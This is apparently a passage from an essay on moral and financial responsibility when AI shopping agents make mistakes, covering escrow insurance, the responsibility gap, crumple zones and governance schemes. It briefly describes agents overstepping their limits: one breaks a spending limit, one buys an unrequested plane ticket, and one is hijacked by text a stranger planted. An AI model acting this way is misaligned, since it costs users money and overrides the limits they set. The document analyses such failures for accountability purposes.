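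4. Release: The settlement system releases the $10 after the required approvals.
5. Check: The hired agent submits the bank's receipt, and an evaluator compares it with the agreement.
6. Settlement: If the job succeeded, the hired agent's side receives the $2 and gets its collateral back. If it failed, Andy gets the fee back and can claim his loss, up to the policy's limit. The hired agent's side may lose its collateral.

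Under the approval rule, A ∧ (U ∨ H), the assistant (A) must approve a payment, and so must either the underwriter (U) or the human user (H). The money can therefore move without the user approving the payment. If the user declines the premium, or the other side refuses to put up collateral, the job goes ahead only if the user signs a statement accepting the full risk. That signed statement is much better evidence of consent to a risk than a general warning about mistakes, especially if the user has just turned down cover at a stated price.

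The system releases money only if the amount and destination match the agreement. Like AP2's mandates, it would block the payments in Cases 2 and 3 if the written agreement stated the right limit and payee. In Case 1, the evaluator would have to decide whether a year's subscription counts as restocking, which the standard leaves to the parties' written terms. *RAILS* (2026) proposes adding a clearing layer beneath such standards to grade the evidence before anyone pays.

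Hua and colleagues tested the design in a simulation of 5,000 jobs, which was meant to probe the mechanism and not to estimate real failure rates. The simulated underwriter estimates the chance of failure as

p̂ = p(1 − fn) + (1 − p)fp

where p is the true chance, fn is the share of bad jobs it misses and fp is the share of good jobs it wrongly flags. For a principal M, it sets the premium at

Π = p̂(1 − σ)M(1 + λ)

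where σ is the share of the principal that the collateral covers and λ is a markup for costs and profit.

Small underwriting errors can make this insurance expensive. Suppose a $480 job fails 1% of the time, and the underwriter misses 10% of bad jobs and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. Its estimate is then 2.88%, nearly three times the true risk. With collateral of 3% and a markup of 20%, the premium is about $16, although the average loss is only $4.80.

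The simulated users estimate the risk from 100 past transactions, with some random error added. At a 1% failure rate, about 37% of such samples contain no failures, so many users would see little reason to buy cover. A provider could avoid leaving them uninsured by including cover in every subscription. In the earlier example of broken spending limits, that would cost 48 cents per user per year before administration and fraud.

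## Moral responsibility and the proposals for sharing it

Insurance can reimburse a user's $480 loss without anyone admitting a mistake. She may still want to know whose fault it was, and whether anybody owes her an explanation or an apology. The law doesn't settle these questions, because the party who is legally liable isn't always the one to blame.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that some machines make mistakes for which nobody is to blame. The operator of an ordinary machine learns from the manual what it will do, and this transfers control from the maker to the operator. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

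A machine that learns while it works is harder to place. Matthias imagines an elevator system that studies the traffic in an office tower and adjusts itself by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The building's staff didn't tell the elevator to do that. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted it, because the elevator had changed its own settings since installation. The argument runs:

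1. A person is to blame for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. Nobody has enough control over a learning machine, or can foresee well enough what it will do in a particular case.
3. So nobody is to blame for what it does.

Matthias calls this the responsibility gap and applies the argument to legal liability as well as blame. He thinks society has to either accept the gap or stop using such machines, and he considers stopping unrealistic.

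Most philosophers accept something like premise 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, most accounts of moral responsibility require a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences and a free choice.

Premise 2 is less secure, at least for today's agents. The elevator kept learning while in use, whereas the developer of a language model usually finishes training it before release. After that, the changes are mostly in the text the agent reads and the memories it saves. The provider can run the agent through thousands of test errands and measure how often it breaks a spending limit, but still can't predict which user's order will go wrong.

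Matthias anticipated this point and objected in a footnote that a statistic about how well most elevators run can't rule out a particular one failing, and so doesn't help to decide who is responsible. But we often blame people on the basis of statistics. A restaurant that leaves chicken out overnight can't know which customer will fall ill, and we don't accept that as an excuse.

### Replies to the argument

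One reply is that people can be responsible for the decision to delegate even if they couldn't foresee the result. A provider that knows its agent sometimes breaks spending limits, and releases it without an easy check, is to blame for releasing it. A user who gives an untested agent her bank login has made a similar choice. Matthias partly concedes this point, allowing that the elevator's manufacturer may be responsible for selling it without proper warnings.

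This reply doesn't cover mistakes that happen even though everyone took reasonable care. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci 2021) describes Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller's view that such mistakes are acceptable, provided that the AI's makers reduce failures as far as is technically feasible and keep the risk to each person low. They would accept these failures just as they accept that bridges occasionally collapse when nobody could reasonably have prevented it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that this assumes we already know what reasonable care is. Engineers have settled standards for bridges, but people are still arguing about the standards for AI. The standard seems clear enough for a $50 limit, because a separate program can enforce it. It is much less clear how carefully an agent has to interpret the word "restock."

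Another reply is that a group can be to blame even when none of its members is. At an agent provider, one team may measure errors, another write the payment software and a third choose the launch date. Each team might have a fair excuse, but the company decided to divide the work that way. Critics object that a company can't feel guilt, and that blaming it lets its managers escape blame. The company can still apologize, pay compensation and change how it works, which is most of what the user wants.

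*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) proposes "shared responsibilization" for medical AI, in which the people and organizations involved would voluntarily take on some responsibility for errors, even those that aren't strictly their fault. An agent provider could do the same by promising to refund every purchase that breaks a stated limit. The proposal's weakness is that it doesn't oblige anyone to take on this responsibility.

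A person can have a duty to repair harm without being to blame for it. If a woman's dog slips a sound leash and digs up the neighbor's roses, she should offer to replace them, however careful she was. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) support strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent a harm, so that the victim doesn't have to bear it as bad luck. Matthias could accept this without giving up his conclusion about blame, but the responsibility gap matters less if the user gets her money back whether or not anyone is to blame.

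*Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* takes a more optimistic view than Matthias and challenges people who worry about such gaps. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the gaps are worrying because people who always have an excuse have less reason to be careful, victims are less likely to be compensated, and people who can't find anyone to blame may pick a scapegoat. Strict liability addresses the lack of compensation and partly restores the incentive to be careful, but it does little to prevent scapegoating.

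### What is missing in each case

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that "the responsibility gap" is really at least four problems:

- Culpability gap: nobody deserves blame, because everyone involved has a legitimate excuse.
- Moral accountability gap: people can't explain to one another why something happened. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic program, for instance, can't give the patient its reasons.
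- Public accountability gap: a public body can't explain its decisions to citizens, perhaps because a private contractor built the software and won't disclose how it works.
- Active responsibility gap: the people who design or use a system don't see preventing harm as their job, or lack the skill or motivation to do it.

Case 1, the vague instruction, comes closest to a culpability gap, because the user wrote an ordinary sentence and the provider may have tested its agent thoroughly. It also leaves a gap in moral accountability, because even the engineers may be unable to say why "restock" led to a year's contract that day. The agent will give reasons if asked, but they may not describe what caused the order.

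In Case 2, the broken limit, there is no culpability gap if the provider knew that its spending limit was only a sentence in a prompt. The problem began earlier, as a failure of active responsibility. The model team may have assumed that the payment software would enforce limits, while the payment team may have assumed that the model would obey them.

In Case 3, the hijack, the stranger who planted the text is clearly to blame. The user's problem is that nobody can find this person. The provider may share the blame, as a hotel would for a theft if it left room keys on the front desk. That depends on what precautions the provider took.

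In Case 4, the late revocation, the user did what she was supposed to do. If the provider received her message on Monday, it might explain that its system hadn't processed the message by Tuesday, but that delay would still result from how someone designed the system. If she told only one of several companies, each may accurately describe its own part while none can explain why the order went through. Better records could close this accountability gap.

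None of the cases has a public accountability gap as it stands, but the coffee order would create one if the office belonged to a city's parks department. Taxpayers could then ask why the city had spent $480 on coffee, and saying that the agent ordered it would be a poor answer.

### Many hands and other barriers

Matthias thought responsibility disappears because of how learning machines work. Eight years earlier, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had blamed how companies make and sell software. Her 1996 paper *Accountability in a Computerized Society* describes four barriers to accountability, which Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later applied to machine learning.

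The problem of many hands arises when so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to tell who caused it. Nissenbaum finds it at four levels: no single person in a company makes all the decisions about a product, separate teams write its parts, it depends on other companies' programs, and hardware can fail. The chain of companies behind an agent's coffee order has the same problem. General-purpose models make it worse, because it is unclear whether the developer should have stated what the model was unsuitable for or the company using it should have checked. Cooper and colleagues still consider tracing such harms a solvable technical problem.

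"Bugs" are a barrier to accountability because people treat them as a natural hazard of software. But as tools improve, errors that once looked inevitable start to look negligent. An agent exceeding its spending limit could once have passed for a quirk of language models. Providers can now enforce the limit outside the model, so relying on the model to follow it is a choice.

Statistics can provide a similar excuse. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, engineers build a system that detects tumors with 94% accuracy. They might excuse each missed tumor by pointing out that the system performs as promised. But people decided that 94% was good enough, and they should be able to defend that decision to a patient whose tumor the system missed.

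The third barrier is blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum likens to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet caused the injury but had no intent, and people who blame only the bullet never identify who fired it. The fourth is ownership without liability, in which software companies claim strong property rights in their products while disclaiming responsibility for failures, much as agent providers do in their terms.

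Cooper and colleagues add that a company can make the user a scapegoat. They cite accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot as an example of a company blaming misuse when the expected use was unclear.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people in automated systems can protect the technology much as the front of a car protects its passengers by crumpling in a crash. When the system fails, the blame falls on the nearest human operator, who had little control over it.

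Her main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level they needed, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error." The operators had made serious mistakes, but somebody else had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe.

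In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, and video showed her looking down just before the crash. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber "would likely not be at fault." Investigators later reported that the car's software had failed to recognize the pedestrian, and that Volvo's factory-installed automatic braking was disabled while Uber's system was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

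Not every failure produces a crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell mainly on the manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients' reports of pain. The news also came out slowly, after investigators had identified the software error. Blame is more likely to fall on operators when the public wants an explanation quickly, and when the operators could see that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it.

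### When it is fair to blame the user

A user who supervises an agent is in a somewhat similar position. Her name is on the order, and there may be a record that she clicked "approve." The provider's design decisions are much harder to see. Elish warns that people may not use their legal rights if they believe they are at fault. Even Summer Yue blamed herself for the loss of her inbox. A user with less expertise might conclude that there was no point in complaining.

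The comparison is imperfect because the operators at Three Mile Island were doing their jobs, whereas a user chooses to have an agent, can stop using it, and benefits from the time it saves. When an agent wastes her money, she is also the victim as well as the person accused, so the blame mostly affects whether she gets the money back.

Elish's concept applies only when the person blamed had little control. It is fair to blame a supervising user for missing an error if she knew that checking was her job, had enough information to notice the error, and had enough time and a working way to stop it. The checking must also be something people can actually do. A rare, clear prompt can meet these conditions, but the fiftieth prompt of an afternoon doesn't. Geoffrey Fowler's agent ordered eggs without asking him, so his case doesn't meet them either.

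Users deserve more blame for what they choose than for what they fail to notice. If a user tells an agent to get a refund by lying to a shop, she is to blame for the lie. If a clinic employee connects an agent to patients' records just to book a lunch, she has put other people at risk for very little benefit. A user's fault doesn't reduce the provider's, because both can be entirely to blame for their own carelessness. Blame differs in this way from the $480, where each extra dollar one party pays is a dollar less for another to pay.

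### Who must do what under the main schemes

Several proposals would assign responsibilities before anything goes wrong. An early one is *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper that Yonadav Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI published in December 2023. It gives duties to the model developer, the "system deployer" (in effect, the agent provider) and the user. In one example, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have refused to let an unreliable agent buy things, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent.

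The white paper recommends seven practices: testing whether an agent suits the task, limiting its actions and requiring approval for some of them, giving it cautious defaults, making its activity visible, monitoring it automatically, making it traceable and keeping it easy to stop. Most of this work falls to the developer and the deployer. OpenAI's current terms for Dots, by contrast, make the user responsible for what the agent does. A contract and a list of good practices serve different purposes, so OpenAI can follow both. Still, the white paper names four parties that could have prevented the plane ticket purchase, and the user would have to pay for it under terms like these.

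Singapore's framework is for organizations that use agents, whether they build them or buy them. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority in January, asks them to:

- assess the risks and limit what the agent can reach,
- make people "meaningfully accountable," by dividing responsibilities among staff and outside vendors and requiring human approval at important points,
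- test the agent before release, introduce it gradually and monitor it afterwards, and
- tell users what the agent can do, what data it can access and what they are responsible for.

According to the framework, people can't watch every step, and organizations should regularly audit human oversight because reviewers come to trust a system that is usually right. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that an update on May 20 added case studies and more on automation bias and agents supplied by other companies.

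IMDA's scheme suits the coffee cases if the user works for a company that follows it. The company would have decided in advance whether the agent may buy subscriptions and who approves a $480 order. A person shopping at home has no such organization between her and the provider, so telling her about her responsibilities would protect her only if she could carry them out.

The Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev and colleagues covers longer chains, in which agents delegate to other agents or to people. Whoever delegates should consider how critical the task is, whether anyone can check the result and whether it can be undone, then choose a capable delegate and set boundaries. The paper takes the idea of a "span of control", the number of workers one manager can supervise, from management research. It applies the idea to how many agents a person can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an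 acceptably low error rate. This helps counter the crumple zone, because an overloaded supervisor is evidence that someone planned the work badly.

Tomašev and colleagues worry about a "zone of indifference," the range of instructions that a delegate carries out without thinking. If agent A slightly misreads a request and passes it to B, which passes it to C, nobody may notice the mistake. Agents therefore also have a duty to question instructions that are permitted but ambiguous. In Case 1, the agent would ask whether "restock" meant a subscription.

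The paper also proposes stricter "liability firebreaks" for tasks that nobody can undo. A firebreak would be a point in a chain of agents where some party has to either accept liability for everything further along or stop and ask the user for new authority. That party has to be a person or a company. Tomašev and colleagues define delegation as including a transfer of responsibility and accountability, which makes sense between two companies, but transferring them to software would leave the user with nobody to hold to account.

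These schemes give shops and banks few responsibilities. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* partly addresses this by proposing that platforms disclose how they treat agents. It also proposes that agents disclose their purpose and who authorized them, and it defends a user's right to delegate.

| Scheme | Agent provider or deploying organization | User | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
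| OpenAI's 2023 white paper | Test, limit and monitor the agent, and keep it traceable | Choose suitable tasks, and stop the agent if necessary | Model developer: train cautious defaults |
| IMDA | Divide responsibilities, set approval points and audit oversight | Use the agent responsibly, after receiving information or training | Outside vendors: accept defined responsibilities |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Build agents that question ambiguous requests | Match the task to the agent, set boundaries and monitor | Agents that delegate further: apply the same checks |
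| *The Agentic Web* | Disclose the agent's purpose and who authorized it | Authorize the agent | Platforms: disclose their rules, and restrict agents only to prevent concrete harm |

All four proposals describe what people should do beforehand. They give much less guidance on who should pay if everyone does it and the user still loses $480. The European Law Institute's model rules for digital assistants come closer to an answer because they limit when an assistant's unexpected acts bind a consumer.

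### Five principles and the four cases

The schemes and the philosophical arguments draw on five principles for choosing who should answer for a loss. Matthias relies on two of them, control and knowledge. OpenAI's cheesecake example is about who could have prevented the mistake. Cooper and colleagues mention that people sometimes hold a party accountable because it can afford to bear the loss. They also complain that developers keep the benefits of these systems while their liability stays obscure, which suggests that whoever benefits should pay.

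The table shows whom each principle points to.

| | Case 1 (vague instruction) | Case 2 (broken limit) | Case 3 (hijack) | Case 4 (late revocation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | User and provider | Provider | Stranger, then provider | Whoever could still stop the agent |
| Knowledge | User about the coffee, provider about the agent | Provider | Stranger, though the provider knows that hijacks happen | Whoever she told on Monday |
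| Benefit | User, shop and provider | Shop and provider, and the user if she keeps the coffee | Stranger | Shop, and the user if she keeps the goods |
| Ability to prevent | Provider, and to some extent the user | Provider | Provider and bank, since the stranger won't | Whoever she told on Monday |
| Ability to bear the loss | Provider or a large shop | Provider or bank | Bank or a large provider | Provider, bank or a large shop |

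Case 2 is the easiest because control, knowledge and ability to prevent all point to the provider. The user's benefit complicates this only if she keeps the coffee. Suppose she drinks two monthly deliveries, worth $40 each, before noticing the subscription. It seems fair for her to pay $80 and for the provider to cover the other $400 if the shop won't cancel. Her benefit determines how much she should pay, but it doesn't make the broken limit her fault.

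The principles conflict more in Case 1, and some of that conflict is about facts. If nearly everyone who asks an agent to "restock" something wants a single purchase, the provider should have known that and made the agent ask. If half of them want regular deliveries, the agent made a reasonable guess, and a few more words from the user would have prevented the loss. The provider could find out from what its users cancel. The number of extra questions also matters, since too many would make users careless.

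Responsibility in Case 4 also depends mostly on facts. Once we know whom the user told and whether that company had time to act, we usually find that the same party had control, knowledge and the ability to prevent the purchase. If she told the provider on Monday morning and it kept buying on Tuesday, we can see that the provider was at fault without a moral theory. The case is harder if the shop had already accepted the order when her message arrived, because we then have to ask whether anyone could still have canceled it.

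Better evidence wouldn't resolve Case 3. Suppose everybody agrees that the provider took every reasonable precaution, the bank had no warning and the stranger has vanished. Judged by control and knowledge, only the stranger is responsible. The bank could spread the $480 across millions of customers, while the user might miss her rent. Some people think this is reason enough for the bank to pay. Others think it unfair to charge a company, however rich, for a crime it had no part in. Matthias notes that when nobody is at fault, society often shares the cost through taxes and insurance. Making the bank refund its customers has a similar effect if it passes the cost on to them in small fees.

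Ability to bear a loss is a poor guide to blame, though. If a startup and Meta are equally careless in releasing an agent, they are equally at fault, even though Meta has more money. The cheapest-preventer argument has a similar limit, since a rule can be efficient even when the party it requires to pay did nothing wrong. People who disagree about Case 3 may therefore be answering different questions, about who deserves blame or who should pay. If they are discussing payment, they still face a moral choice between protecting the person who would suffer most and sparing a party that did no wrong.

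### Whether a human is always accountable

A slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, discussed in the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023), warns that because a computer can never be held accountable, it must never make a management decision. Companies now let software make many decisions, and newer guidance instead calls for humans to be accountable. Singapore's framework, as summarized in Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, emphasizes that "humans are ultimately accountable." OpenAI's 2023 white paper proposes that at least one "human entity," which may be a company, be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm.

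The slogan is useful because it rules out blaming the model for a $480 order, but it doesn't specify which human is accountable. In Case 2 the candidates include the user, the engineer who left the limit in a prompt, the manager who approved the release and the executive who set the deadline. A provider could satisfy the slogan by choosing the user every time, which would put her in the crumple zone.

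Cooper and colleagues take four questions from the political scientist Mark Bovens: who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. "A human is accountable" barely answers the first question and leaves the other three unanswered. A fuller answer for Case 2 might be that the provider's head of payments must explain any broken spending limit to the affected user within ten days, and to a regulator if it happens often.

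Such a statement can hold even if Matthias is right that nobody deserves blame for some mistakes, because a company can give someone the duty to explain and repair an error whoever caused it. The company has to assign that duty before the error happens. Afterwards, everyone involved has a reason to say someone else is responsible, and the user is an easy choice because the order is in their name.
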